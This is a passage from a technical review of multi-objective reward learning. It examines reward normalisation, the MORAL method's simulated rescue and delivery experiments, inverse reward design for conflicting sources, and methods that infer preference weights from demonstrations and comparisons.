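All these scales also depend on the situations they cover. On a day with a single parcel, the best delivery return is 1, and a divisor computed for that day alone makes the parcel count as much as a hundred parcels on a busy day. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore prefer to fix the scale across all the decisions somebody might face. They prove that scaling each decision separately can lead to cycles, in which a person chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A.

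Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that variance normalisation can recommend a sequence of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory. An agent avoids this if it fixes positive divisors once and plans over the whole sequence. Its policy then maximises a single sum with positive weights, so it must be Pareto-optimal.

Ecoffet and Lehman average the variance over the situations that the agent visits, so some situations can have higher stakes than others. However, the divisors then depend on the policy, and the policy on the divisors. In one small example they constructed, choosing either of two actions changes the variances in a way that favours the other, and their algorithm would switch back and forth for ever. (Methods for language models that rescale rewards during training, which a later section covers, also have divisors that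 move.)

Ecoffet and Lehman also write their rule in a form that makes plain what normalisation does. When the standard deviations are constant, the agent maximises an ordinary weighted sum in which each theory's weight is its credence divided by its standard deviation. The same is true of every divisor in this section. Weights $w_i$ on rewards divided by $c_i$ lead to the same optimal policies as weights on the raw rewards of

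$$v_i = \frac{w_i/c_i}{\sum_j w_j/c_j}.$$

Dividing the robot's delivery reward by 100 and its help reward by 1, then weighting each by one half, is equivalent to giving the raw rewards weights of about 0.01 and 0.99. The returns alone cannot show that this is the right exchange rate between deliveries and help. In *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, Tarsney argues that the general methods for comparing moral theories appear fatally flawed, and would compare only theories that share enough principles to provide a common measure.

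Money is one candidate for a common measure. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *Fair Utilitarianism*, note that applied economists often use monetary criteria because it is hard to say how to compare utilities. A commenter on Armstrong's 2018 post proposed giving one extra dollar the same value under every theory. The commenter conceded that this could go wrong for a theory that assigns little value to dollars, since the values it assigns to other things would be scaled up enormously. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest instead asking people what the agent should do in various situations and inferring the exchange rate from their answers.

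MORAL learns its weights from comparisons, so it can compensate for a poorly chosen divisor. If the divisor for one objective's reward is twice as large as it should be, the learner can double that objective's weight relative to the others. A poor scale therefore mainly increases the number of comparisons needed. If a designer instead normalises the rewards and sets equal weights by hand, nothing corrects the error, and the divisors determine how many parcels count as much as one person.

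## Simulated experiments that learn the reward functions

In a simulation, researchers can write down the true reward functions, hide them from the learner and check how much of them it recovers. Peschl and colleagues tested MORAL, their two-stage method, this way.

### One reward function for each expert

On each expert's demonstrations, MORAL runs adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains two neural networks against each other. One network is a policy that learns to imitate the expert. The other is a discriminator, which looks at a single step and estimates the probability that it came from the expert and not from the policy. The discriminator has the form

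$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a\mid s)},$$

where π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the current policy takes the action, and *f* is the function to be learned. The policy's reward is log *D* − log(1 − *D*), so it earns more for steps that look like the expert's. Substituting the formula for *D* gives

$$\log D - \log(1-D) = f(s,a) - \log \pi(a\mid s).$$

This is a reward of *f* plus the entropy bonus from Theorem 3.1. If the policy matches the expert exactly, the discriminator can do no better than *D* = ½, so *f* = log π. An action that the expert takes 90 per cent of the time then has a reward of about −0.1, and one taken 1 per cent of the time has about −4.6.

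The function *f* is the expert's marginal reward function. MORAL divides it by the imitation policy's return, as described earlier, then keeps it fixed. The designer can add a hand-written reward for the agent's main task to the list.

### Learning the weights during training

The second stage trains the agent and learns the weights at the same time:

1. Start with a prior in which all non-negative weight vectors of length at most one are equally likely.
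2. Average the weight vectors over the current distribution, and train the agent for a while on the weighted sum with those average weights.
3. During this training, sample pairs of the agent's own trajectories and keep the most informative pair.
4. Ask a person which of the two trajectories is better.
5. Update the distribution over weights and return to step 2.

The agent therefore trains on a single reward at any moment, and the designer needs one policy instead of one for every set of weights. Theorem 3.1 requires the weights in each vector to sum to one, but this prior doesn't. This lets the learner adjust a vector's length to how consistent the answers are, because a longer weight vector has the same effect in the Bradley–Terry model as a higher reliability β.

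The update in step 5 multiplies the prior by the probability of every answer so far:

$$p(\mathbf w \mid q_1,\dots,q_n) \propto p(\mathbf w)\prod_{t=1}^n p(q_t\mid \mathbf w).$$

The resulting distribution has no simple formula, so MORAL samples from it with a random walk that visits weight vectors in proportion to their probability.

To choose a question in step 3, MORAL gives each pair of trajectories the score

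$$\min\Big(\mathbb E_{\mathbf w}\big[1-p(\tau_1\succ\tau_2\mid\mathbf w)\big],\ \mathbb E_{\mathbf w}\big[1-p(\tau_2\succ\tau_1\mid\mathbf w)\big]\Big).$$

The first term is the share of the distribution that the answer "τ₁ is better" would remove, and the second is the share that the opposite answer would remove. A pair scores well only if each answer would remove a large share.

With the Bradley–Terry model, this rule's two terms sum to one, so the highest possible score is one half. Two identical trajectories get that score, although comparing them reveals nothing. In an appendix, Peschl and colleagues simplify the sampling by replacing the Bradley–Terry probability with min(1, exp(**w**·Δ)), where Δ is the difference between the two return vectors. It isn't clear whether they also use this to choose questions. If they do, identical trajectories score zero, which removes the flaw. For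 the delivery robot's normalised returns, the first question would then be about A and C, which score about 0.14, rather than A and B, which score about 0.02.

### Saving people and fighting a fire

The first test, Emergency, takes place on a six-by-six grid. The agent and six lost people start in random positions, and the agent has 75 time steps. A hand-written reward gives the agent 0.1 for each step it spends at a fire extinguisher in the corner. MORAL learns about saving people from 50 demonstrations by a simulated expert that only saves people. The simulated person who answers the questions prefers the trajectory that saves more people, and considers time at the extinguisher only to break ties.

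Finding suitable weights by hand is difficult even here. In his thesis, Peschl tried a range of weights on the extinguisher reward and gave the remaining weight to the learned reward. At about 0.2, the agent saved everyone and spent the remaining time at the extinguisher. At 0.15 it spent much less time there, and at 0.25 it no longer saved everyone. Because the learned reward also varies between runs, a weight that works in one run may not work in another.

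MORAL found a good trade-off with 25 answers. Peschl and colleagues compared MORAL with the method of Christiano and colleagues, which learns one reward model from comparisons alone. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Method | People saved, out of 6 | Steps at the extinguisher, out of 75 | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORAL | 5.76 | 40.08 | 25 |
| Single reward model | 5.62 | 12.32 | 1,000 |

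With only 10 answers, MORAL already saved everyone consistently but spent less time at the extinguisher.

The difference between 25 and 1,000 comparisons exaggerates MORAL's advantage. As Peschl points out, MORAL also had demonstrations and the exact reward for the extinguisher, whereas the single reward model had to learn about both objectives from the comparisons. He also left out the ensemble of reward models that Christiano and colleagues used to pick informative questions, because they had found that it sometimes hurts performance.

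It is still surprising that the single reward model did so badly on the extinguisher after 1,000 answers and more training steps than MORAL used in both stages together. Peschl and colleagues suggest that the network forgot about the extinguisher as it learned about saving people, but they didn't test this. The answers may also be part of the reason, since they give information about the extinguisher only when two trajectories save the same number of people.

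### Deliveries, help and cleaning

The second test, Delivery, is larger and includes a conflict between experts. On a 16-by-16 grid there are 12 places to deliver parcels, 12 people who need help, 12 dirty tiles and 8 vases, which break if the agent steps on them. An episode lasts 50 steps, too few to finish even one kind of task. One simulated expert helps people, another cleans tiles, and both avoid the vases. Each expert provides 1,000 demonstrations. Deliveries have a hand-written reward that ignores vases.

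The simulated person has a target mix of deliveries, help and cleaning, such as 1:2:3, and prefers the trajectory whose mix is closer to the target in KL divergence. Peschl and colleagues trained a separate agent for each of the 25 distinct mixes that the numbers 1, 2 and 3 can form, and used 25 answers for each agent.

Most of the agents ended up close to their targets. The largest divergences were around 0.04, about the same as for an agent that aimed for equal shares and achieved 47, 29 and 24 per cent. This is better than one might expect, because the answers don't follow the model MORAL assumes. A person whose target is 1:1:1 prefers a trajectory with one delivery, one person helped and one tile cleaned to a trajectory with six, five and five, although any non-negative weights favour the second. MORAL probably still works because training raises all three totals anyway, so the answers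 are only needed to set the balance between them.

Agents with more weight on deliveries broke more vases, as expected, since the delivery reward ignores vases. But with suitable weights, some agents delivered a fair number of parcels and broke few vases. They had learned to avoid vases solely from demonstrations in which nobody broke one.

To see how much worse agents perform with learned rewards, Peschl removed deliveries from the task and compared MORAL with agents trained on hand-written rewards for helping and cleaning. MORAL's agents helped and cleaned slightly less, but broke far fewer vases. The hand-written rewards included no penalty for breaking vases, so we can't tell from the comparison whether MORAL's agents did less because they walked around vases or because the learned rewards were inaccurate.

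The comparison with a single reward model is less fair here than in Emergency. The model received 5,000 answers, and the simulated person preferred trajectories whose results were closer to those that MORAL had already achieved. A trajectory that beat MORAL on every objective would therefore lose to one that equalled it. The single reward model loosely matched the three target mixes tested, but it didn't learn to avoid vases for the two that favoured help or cleaning. Peschl and colleagues suspect that the questions rarely included trajectories with few broken vases. If so, this is a good argument for demonstrations, which can show the learner behaviour that the questions might miss.

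### Informative questions and careless answers

Peschl and colleagues repeated the Delivery experiment with randomly chosen questions. MORAL's own questions led to mixes closer to the targets, and the results kept improving up to 50 questions. With random questions, the results were worse after 50 than after 25. Both methods draw on the agent's recent trajectories, which become more alike as training proceeds. A random pair of similar trajectories provides little information about the weights, whereas MORAL selects pairs that still differ.

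With very few questions, random ones did better than those MORAL chose. Peschl thinks this is because the agent trains on the average weights. Suppose the true weights are equal. An informative first answer removes much of the distribution on one side, which moves the average away from the truth, and the average moves back only once later answers have removed parts of the other sides. Random questions remove less, so the average stays nearer to its starting point, which is also equal weights. Above about 10 questions, MORAL's divergence from the targets was less than half that of random questions.

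To imitate human error, Peschl and colleagues replaced some of the 50 answers with coin tosses. Replacing 10 per cent of them made the results clearly worse, and replacing more had a smaller additional effect. With 30 per cent replaced, about 15 per cent of the answers were wrong, since a coin toss is right half the time, but MORAL still did slightly better than random questions with perfect answers. In the simpler fire task, Peschl found that the same amount of noise did not significantly change the average result but made runs less consistent.

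Coin tosses are mild errors because they favour no particular weights and tend to cancel out. A consistent error, such as a person always overlooking cleaning, would push the weights in the same direction with every answer.

### Hostile answers

Peschl and colleagues tested whether someone could make the Delivery agent do damage by giving harmful answers. They gave the agent only the two learned rewards, without the one for deliveries, and answered 25 questions by always preferring the trajectory that broke more vases. In three runs, the average number of broken vases still fell during training. The answers affect only the weights, the weights can't be negative, and both experts avoided vases, so MORAL couldn't reward the agent for breaking them.

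They state an important condition, that every marginal reward function must lead to safe behaviour. The delivery reward doesn't meet this condition. They did not test including it, but hostile answers would probably increase its weight, since agents that concentrate on deliveries break more vases.

The thesis supports the result with a theorem. When the agent can produce any distribution over trajectories, Theorem 3.1 makes its policy a geometric average of the experts' distributions $p_i$. Suppose each expert *i* gives every trajectory in some harmful set a probability below $\delta_i$. The agent then gives each harmful trajectory a probability of at most

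$$\frac{\prod_i \delta_i^{\,w_i}}{\sum_\tau \prod_i p_i(\tau)^{w_i}}.$$

Peschl concludes that the agent can be made as safe as we like if the experts are careful enough. But the denominator depends on how much the experts' behaviour overlaps, and it can be tiny when the experts disagree.

Suppose one expert helps people 98.99 per cent of the time, cleans 0.01 per cent of the time and breaks vases 1 per cent of the time, and a second expert has the figures for helping and cleaning swapped. With equal weights, the geometric averages before rescaling are 0.00995 for helping, 0.00995 for cleaning and 0.01 for breaking vases. After rescaling, the agent breaks vases about a third of the time. This happens because each expert almost never does what the other usually does, so their averages for helping and cleaning are as low as the average for breaking vases, which both do occasionally. Each expert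 therefore needs to be safe and also to give enough probability to what the other usually does. The experts in Delivery presumably met the second condition, because an agent can help and clean in the same episode.

The protection blocks honest corrections as well as hostile ones. If both experts avoid a shortcut out of habit rather than because it is dangerous, no answers can teach the agent to take it.

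### Learned rewards can fail when reused

MORAL's second stage trains a new policy on fixed reward functions, and Peschl and colleagues report that this reduced performance. During the first stage, the discriminator keeps correcting the reward as the imitation policy changes. Once the reward is fixed, a new policy can reach situations that the discriminator rarely saw, where the learned rewards may be nearly meaningless. In Delivery, the drop in performance was small enough that Peschl didn't try to fix it, but he expects that a real solution will require substantial progress in inverse reinforcement learning.

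His thesis also shows that good imitation is weak evidence of a good reward function. In the fire task, policies trained on 10 to 2,000 demonstrations saved nearly everyone. But with 10 to 50 demonstrations, the discriminator memorised them and could distinguish the policy's steps from the expert's even when the policy behaved much like the expert. The learned rewards were then larger and varied more between runs. With 500 demonstrations, the discriminator could no longer make this distinction. The published Emergency experiment used 50, so its learned reward may have had this problem.

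Nearly all the evidence for MORAL comes from simulated experts and answers. The main exception in this line of work is Peschl's May 2021 abstract, which used 10 human demonstrations of an agent picking up lost workers in a burning warehouse. With a weight of 0.1 on the learned reward, the agent both picked up workers and spent time on its main task. But Peschl set that weight by hand, so the experiment doesn't test whether people's answers can determine the weights. Both of MORAL's worlds are small and full of things to do, so the agent can easily find useful comparisons by chance. Peschl expects MORAL's advantage over random questions to shrink where rewards are rarer, and suggests adding a second policy that looks for informative trajectories.

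### When a conflict means that a reward is wrong

MORAL treats a conflict between two reward functions as a disagreement between people that another person's answers can settle. When both rewards are supposed to describe the same person's preferences, a conflict means that at least one is wrong. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always chooses cake. She may have said "toast" to impress her friends, or she may be giving in to temptation when she chooses cake, even though she wants to eat better.

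Bayes's rule handles conflicting sources badly. If each source is confident, every candidate reward is very unlikely according to at least one of them, and the few candidates that end up probable after rescaling may be nonsense. Krasheninnikov and colleagues prefer an agent that remains uncertain, keeps its options open and asks for clarification.

They also show that a weighted sum can lose a good habit that both sources lead to. To adapt their example to the delivery robot, suppose policies A and C never break vases, policy B does, and neither reward function includes vases. Maximising either reward alone leaves the vases intact, but maximising the equally weighted sum leads to B.

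Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, combines the behaviour that the rewards produce instead of the rewards themselves. To draw one reward function from its distribution, it goes through three steps:

1. Pick a random share *b* between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of trajectories, taking a share *b* from an agent that follows the first reward and the rest from an agent that follows the second.
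3. Run maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning on the whole set, as if one person had produced it.

Repeating these steps gives a distribution over reward functions. The inverse reinforcement learning in step 3 matches the average features of the simulated trajectories, so an agent trained on the resulting reward earns returns on the line between those of the two original agents. If neither original agent breaks vases, the new agent doesn't either.

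The new agent therefore can't do worse, by the true reward, than the worse of the two original agents. The true return is linear along the line between them, so it is lowest at one of the ends. This assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the same features. The guarantee is also modest, because tossing a coin to decide which reward to follow would satisfy it too.

Halfway along the line between A and C, the robot's returns are (0.5, 0.5), while B's are (0.7, 0.7). If B is harmless, the method misses a policy that is better on both objectives because it stays on the line. A weighted sum finds B whether or not it is harmless.

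Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested the method in a small simulated kitchen. The agent can turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into cake or toast, and it cannot undo any of these steps. One reward gives 3 for cake, the other gives 3 for toast, and both give 1 for pasta. The agent is also penalized for any action that reduces what it could later achieve under the rewards in the distribution. With the basic method, it makes dough, which keeps both cake and toast possible. A more cautious variant builds extra candidate rewards by taking the value of each food from either of these two rewards. One candidate gives 0 for cake and toast and 1 for pasta, so the agent does not use the flour.

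Either choice could be right. If we trust the sources where they agree, pasta is never the best food and the agent should make dough. If both of the 3s might be mistakes, the agent should keep the flour. The researchers used the same two rewards in two tests but counted making dough as a success in one and a failure in the other, so the experiment illustrates the trade-off without showing which version is better.

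The researchers also tested the problem of scale by keeping the reward for toast at 1 and varying the reward for cake between 0.01 and 0.7. Adding the two rewards always led the agent to make toast. Both versions of Multitask Inverse Reward Design were much better at keeping both options open, because even a small reward for cake, on its own, produces an agent that makes cake. However, inverse reinforcement learning sometimes gave dough a negative reward, and the agent did nothing.

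The method would be hard to use in larger worlds, since each draw requires a full run of inverse reinforcement learning. The distribution is meant for an agent that can ask questions, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues leave question-asking to future work.

### Comparisons under stated weights

Separate reward functions can also be learned without demonstrations. Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, show a teacher two segments of behaviour and a weight vector from the simplex, and ask which segment is better under those weights. They then use the Bradley–Terry model to fit a neural network with one output for each objective. The weights are known and the rewards are unknown, the reverse of MORAL's second stage.

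Questions that put all the weight on one objective keep the rewards separate, and questions with mixed weights fix their relative scales. If the network doubled the reward for help and left the other unchanged, it would get some comparisons at weights (0.5, 0.5) wrong. If a perfectly consistent teacher answers enough varied questions about segments of equal length, the answers determine the rewards except for a common factor and constants that cancel, which don't affect the ranking of those segments.

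Drago and colleagues' objection to stated weights applies here. A person comparing two car journeys with a weight of 0.3 on speed and 0.7 on comfort needs to know how much comfort counts as one unit. The teacher in the experiments is a program that computes the weighted sum from the true rewards, so its answers always use the right scales and are never mistaken. It also answers more questions than a person would probably have the patience for. Each round requires 3,000 answers (300 pairs under each of 10 weight vectors), compared with 25 in a whole run of MORAL.

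Mu and colleagues used the learned rewards to train a single policy that takes the weights as an input, and compared it with a policy trained by the same algorithm on the true rewards. They measured expected utility and hypervolume. Expected utility is the average weighted return over randomly drawn weights. Hypervolume is the size of the region of return vectors that the policy matches or beats under some choice of weights, down to a fixed worst point.

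In a game about collecting treasure by submarine, the learned rewards gave about the same expected utility as the true ones. In a task with six nutrients to balance, they matched the true rewards on expected utility and scored higher on hypervolume. They scored lower on hypervolume in a game about gathering gold and gems while avoiding enemies. Rewards are rare in that game, and Mu and colleagues suggest that the model was inaccurate in unusual cases.

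In two more realistic simulations, the learned rewards did better than the true ones. They gave higher expected utility and equal hypervolume when the agent managed an energy store, and did better on both measures when it drove on a three-lane motorway. Mu and colleagues attribute this to the flexibility of preferences, but the teacher computed every answer from the true rewards, so the answers can't contain anything that those rewards lack. The learned rewards were probably easier to train on. On the motorway, the agent with the true rewards improved at first, then got much worse and recovered slowly. These results are better evidence about the training algorithm than about how accurately the method recovers rewards.

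Their proof that comparisons can lead to every policy on a convex Pareto front assumes that the best policy for any weights remains the best for all weights within some fixed distance. This assumption fails at every breakpoint. Taken literally, it would make one policy optimal for all weights, since one could cross the whole simplex in small steps without switching policies. The proof only needs a finite list of weights that covers every optimal policy in the convex coverage set, and such a list exists when a task has finitely many situations and actions.

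Newer methods learn from several teachers without asking them to reason about weights. In *LEMUR* (2026), each simulated teacher has fixed preferences over objectives such as a robot's speed, jump height and energy use. The method learns one reward model from each teacher's comparisons and trains the agent on a weighted sum of these models. This resembles MORAL, but with comparisons instead of demonstrations. Each model represents a teacher's overall preferences rather than a single objective, so its weight sets how much that teacher counts.

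Peschl and colleagues acknowledge that a separate reward function for each person would be impractical with thousands of people. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses clustering to represent the different value systems within a society, but its tests also take place in synthetic environments.

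## Simulated experiments that infer weights for known rewards

When the reward functions are known, an experimenter can choose weights, generate behaviour or answers from them, and check how closely a learner recovers the weights. Several methods train one agent for all weights in advance, so they do not have to find a new optimal policy for each guess at the weights.

### Searching an agent trained for all weights

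In *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019) train a single neural network that takes the weights and the current situation as input and estimates a vector of returns for each action. To update the estimate for one set of weights, the algorithm compares the network's plans under that set and others, and uses the plan that scores best under the weights being updated. A good plan found under one set of weights can therefore improve the policy for another.

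The trained agent then faces a new task that pays a single reward, a weighted sum of the known objectives with hidden weights. The network stays fixed while the algorithm searches over its input:

1. Draw weights at random around the current guess.
2. Play an episode with the policy for those weights, and record the reward.
3. Move the guess towards weights that earned more, and repeat.

The search uses no demonstrations and finds the weights that yield the most reward. A later method, described below, uses a similar agent but searches for the weights that best explain a person's behaviour.

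In one test, the agent walks down a branching tree to one of 64 fruits, each with different amounts of six nutrients. All of the hidden weight is on one nutrient. After 15 episodes, the estimated weight on that nutrient was between 0.75 and 0.96 in all six versions of the task. An estimate of 0.75 may be as good as 1, because the search cannot improve the result further once the agent reaches the best fruit.

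The results were worse in the video game Super Mario Bros., which has five objectives. After 100 episodes, the largest estimated weight was on the right objective in only three of five versions. When the game rewarded only eliminating enemies, the estimated weights were 0.39 for coins and 0.23 for enemies. Yang and colleagues call the alignment good, which seems too favorable. All of these hidden weights were also at corners of the simplex, with all the weight on one objective, so the tests provide little evidence about recovering a mixture.

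### From returns straight to weights

*Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Mannion and Mason, 2023) replaces the search with a second network. Its method, Dynamic Weight-based Preference Inference, also starts with an agent trained for many sets of weights. The agent plays episodes with randomly drawn weights, and the second network learns to predict those weights from the total reward on each objective. Once trained, this network infers weights from a new demonstration in less than a second.

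The clearest test is a game in which a submarine fetches one of ten treasures, and the more valuable ones take longer to reach. Each treasure is the best choice for a known range of weights, and an estimate counts as correct if it falls within that treasure's range. The network got all ten right. Two older methods, related to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm and Syed and Schapire's, got eight and nine right.

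The network's estimates were close to the middle of each range. For the most valuable treasure, which is best when its weight is between 0.51 and 1, the estimate was 0.75. This is expected because all the weights in a range produce the same returns, so the network can't distinguish between them, and training it to minimise squared error makes it predict their average.

The network also got all ten right when the demonstrator wasted one or two steps, but this is a mild error. Three-quarters of the training examples contained similar noise, and a submarine that takes a detour still returns with a treasure whose value identifies the range. If a demonstrator misjudged the trade-off and fetched the wrong treasure, the network would presumably infer the wrong weights.

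In the second environment, the agent collects items near a road and has five objectives. One set of true weights was 0.12 on time, 0.62 on items, 0.12 on traffic rules, 0.13 on collisions and 0.01 on hitting walls. The corresponding estimates were 0.09, 0.64, 0.10, 0.18 and 0.02. One of the older methods put at least 99 per cent of the weight on time in all four scenarios.

In the third environment, the agent gathers coloured items alongside another agent whose goal is to collect only red ones. The average squared error was 86 and 98 per cent lower than for the two older methods, but the network barely distinguished three scenarios with true weights of 0.30, 0.16 and 0.11 on collecting red items. It estimated 0.07, 0.09 and 0.09, even though the demonstrations came from agents trained to act optimally. Perhaps the three agents collected similar totals, in which case no method that uses only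 the totals could do much better.

### Errors that leave the behaviour unchanged

An error in the weights may be harmless. If the true weight on treasure is 0.98 and the estimate is 0.75, the submarine still fetches the right treasure. But another treasure is best only when the weight is between 0.06 and 0.07, so an error of 0.02 there sends the submarine to the wrong place. *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* (2019) uses the term "equivalence region" for a set of weights that share an optimal path.

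Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, measured error in both the weights and the chosen path. Their weight error depends on the angle between the estimated and true weight vectors. Their path error is how much worse the chosen path is than the best path, judged by the true weights. They also compared two ways of choosing questions for a simulated user. One selects questions to reduce uncertainty about the weights, and the other selects two plausible paths for which choosing the wrong one would be the biggest mistake.

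One task had 19 weights, one for travel time and 18 for areas that a mobile robot should seek out or avoid. Both kinds of question produced equally poor estimates of the weights, but with the second kind, the robot found the best path in nearly all trials after five answers. So few answers can be enough because the learner had only 5 to 32 candidate paths for each journey, and five yes-or-no answers can in principle tell 32 paths apart, however many weights there are.

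An error that is harmless in one task can still matter in the next, as it did on the delivery robot's new route. In a driving simulation, Wilde and colleagues tested estimated weights in new traffic situations. Path error in the original situation had a correlation of 0.92 with path error in the new ones, compared with 0.28 for weight error. For the mobile robot, neither measure was predictive. If none of the sensible paths in one journey crosses a certain area, the answers give no information about that area's weight, which may matter on the next journey.

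### Demonstrations, comparisons and instructions

Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023), in *Promptable Behaviors*, compare three sources of evidence for the same weights. A simulated robot looks for an object in a house, with five objectives: saving time, taking a short path, exploring the house, inspecting objects and staying safe. They train one policy on weights drawn at random from the simplex, then keep it fixed and infer a user's weights in one of three ways:

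- From a demonstration, they find the weights under which the policy would most probably have taken the person's actions.
- From comparisons, they fit the weights with the Bradley–Terry model. In a variant, the person compares two groups of trajectories, each made with a different region of weights, and the answer rules out one region.
- From a written instruction, ChatGPT proposes the weights.

Real people supplied the demonstrations and comparisons for five scenarios, such as finding something at midnight without waking a child. Nobody knows the true weights for these scenarios, so the researchers measured the cosine similarity between the inferred weights and weights chosen by human experts. They also showed people a trajectory made for a scenario next to one made for a different scenario, and recorded how often people preferred the first, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

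| Evidence | Number given | Similarity to experts' weights | Preferred by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 1 | 0.71 | 56% |
| Comparison of single trajectories | 50 | 0.36 | 55% |
| Comparison of groups of two | 25 | 0.94 | 65% |
| Comparison of groups of five | 10 | 0.86 | 59% |
| Instruction | 1 | 0.61 | 60% |

Group comparisons performed best. They require fewer answers but no less viewing time, since a person must watch 100 trajectories in all three rows of comparisons. With single trajectories, similarity reached 0.90 only after 500 answers.

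Equal weights give a baseline for the similarity scores. In several examples that the researchers gave ChatGPT, the experts put 0.6 on one objective and 0.1 on each of the other four. Equal weights of 0.2 have a similarity of 0.71 to those weights. If the experts weighted the test scenarios in the same way, the demonstration did no better than ignoring the person and using equal weights, and the instruction did worse. People's choices favour instructions over demonstrations, but only by a small margin.

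Hwang and colleagues report an inequality index of 0.8 for the weights estimated from single comparisons. The standard Gini index has this value when one of five objectives has all the weight. A likely cause of such extreme weights is that the differences in reward were small, which makes the logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability almost linear in the weights. A linear function on the simplex is highest at a corner, so the fit puts all the weight on one objective. With 50 answers, that objective seems to have usually been the wrong one.

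The best method was preferred only 65 per cent of the time. The comparison did not include trajectories made with the experts' own weights, so it's hard to say how much of the shortfall comes from the estimated weights and how much from the policy.

### Shared constraints and separate weights

Demonstrations often come from several people who want different things but obey the same rules. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, try to infer both the rules and the weights without knowing who produced which trajectory. Their algorithm, published in May, repeats three steps:

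1. Estimate the probability that each trajectory came from each type of expert.
2. Adjust each type's weights with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, counting each trajectory in proportion to that probability.
3. Look at the squares that nobody visited, and mark one as forbidden if this makes the demonstrations sufficiently more probable.

The third step works because forbidding an unvisited square removes trajectories from the maximum-entropy model's sum *Z*, so the observed trajectories can only become more probable. This is also true of harmless squares that nobody had reason to visit. Only a threshold on the improvement stops the algorithm from forbidding these squares, and the algorithm still forbade some in the experiments.

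The test used 20 trajectories on a small grid, half from an expert who likes grass and half from one who likes rocks. Neither expert can enter water. The mean squared error for the forbidden squares was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods. Shah and colleagues show the weights only in a chart, where each expert's favourite terrain correctly has a large positive weight.

Separate weights contributed little to this result. Over 50 runs, the average error on the forbidden squares was 0.0267 with one set of weights for everyone and 0.0233 with two. The second set of weights raised the average log-probability of a trajectory by 0.033, which makes 20 trajectories together about twice as probable. That is weak evidence that there are two kinds of expert, and the researchers had to specify the number of kinds themselves.

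### Narrowing the region with invented comparisons

A learner that asks questions can do better if it isn't limited to comparing trajectories the agent has produced. For the delivery robot, those comparisons can only test whether *w* is above or below 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (August 2026), Shi and Knox make up the outcomes to compare. To test whether *w* is above 0.6, they could ask the robot's owner whether 0.4 more deliveries would be worth 0.6 less help.

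The procedure starts with all non-negative weights up to some limit. It computes a central point of the remaining region, asks a question whose dividing line passes through that point, and discards the side that the answer rules out. For *n* objectives and an error tolerance of ε, the number of questions is of order

$$n \log\frac{nR}{\varepsilon},$$

where *R* is the size of the starting region. Halving the tolerance therefore adds a fixed number of questions, roughly in proportion to *n*. With noisy answers, the bound discussed earlier quadruples the number.

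The difference comes from assuming that people never make mistakes. The procedure only asks questions to which either answer is still possible, so the answers can never contradict each other. Shi and Knox count this as an advantage, but it also means that the procedure never checks an earlier answer. Suppose the owner's true *w* is 0.8 and the owner carelessly says that it is below 0.5. Every later question is then about a value below 0.5, so the owner keeps answering "higher" and the estimate approaches 0.5. As a result, the robot follows policy B when it should follow A. The paper reports no experiments, so it is unclear how often real answers would cause this error, or whether people can judge invented outcomes reliably.

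### Missing and neglected objectives

All these methods take the list of objectives as given. Suppose the owner has *w* = 0.8 but prefers policy B to policy A because only A breaks vases. If vases aren't on the list, the learner infers that *w* is below 0.7, and the robot keeps following B in a building with no vases, where the owner would want A. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) describes this problem for robots that learn from people pushing them. The robot may treat a push as a correction to an objective on its list when the person meant to correct something else.

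More data from the same building wouldn't reveal the mistake, because a weight below 0.7 fits all of the owner's choices there. The learner needs a second building, where the owner prefers A and no single weight fits both answers. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), the robot checks for this kind of misfit by estimating how reliably the person's input follows from its current objectives. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the robot asks the person to teach it a new objective.

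Shi and Knox try to prevent omissions at the start by asking why each objective matters. Someone who wants to avoid traffic and roadworks, for example, may really want to save time. Shi and Knox then look for the set of measurements that is easiest to make, and leave out any outcome whose causes the set already covers. This could introduce a new error if an omitted outcome, such as crashes, depends on the combination of speed and wet roads, because separate weights on speed and wetness cannot express that danger.

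Demonstrations can also fail to show how much a person cares about a known objective. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) simulate people who teach a robot arm to carry a utensil or a cup of coffee but ignore one or two of the four relevant objectives. A learner that infers all its weights from the ten demonstrations starts with misleading weights for the ignored objectives and uses its first questions to correct them. Merker and colleagues instead detect which objectives were neglected, using an earlier method from *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026). They keep the estimated weights for the well-taught objectives, treat the weights for the neglected ones as unknown, and assume that the weights for irrelevant ones are near zero. The most informative questions are then mostly about the neglected objectives.

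The resulting behaviour earned 13 per cent more true reward than behaviour from the standard method after five questions, and 11 per cent more after ten. If the detector wrongly flags a well-taught objective, the learner discards good evidence and starts at a disadvantage.

Merker and colleagues also tried telling the simulated person to consider only the neglected objectives when answering. With one neglected objective, this improved performance at first, but performance declined as the questions continued. An answer based only on distance from a person, for example, shows whether the user wants the robot to keep its distance, but not how much the user would sacrifice on other objectives to achieve that.

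## Weights inferred from the behaviour of people and animals

Nobody knows the true weights of a real person or animal, so researchers have to judge inferred weights by how well they predict new behaviour or by how useful they are. But even perfect predictions don't identify one set of weights, because many sets can lead to the same behaviour, as the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

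### Radiotherapy plans

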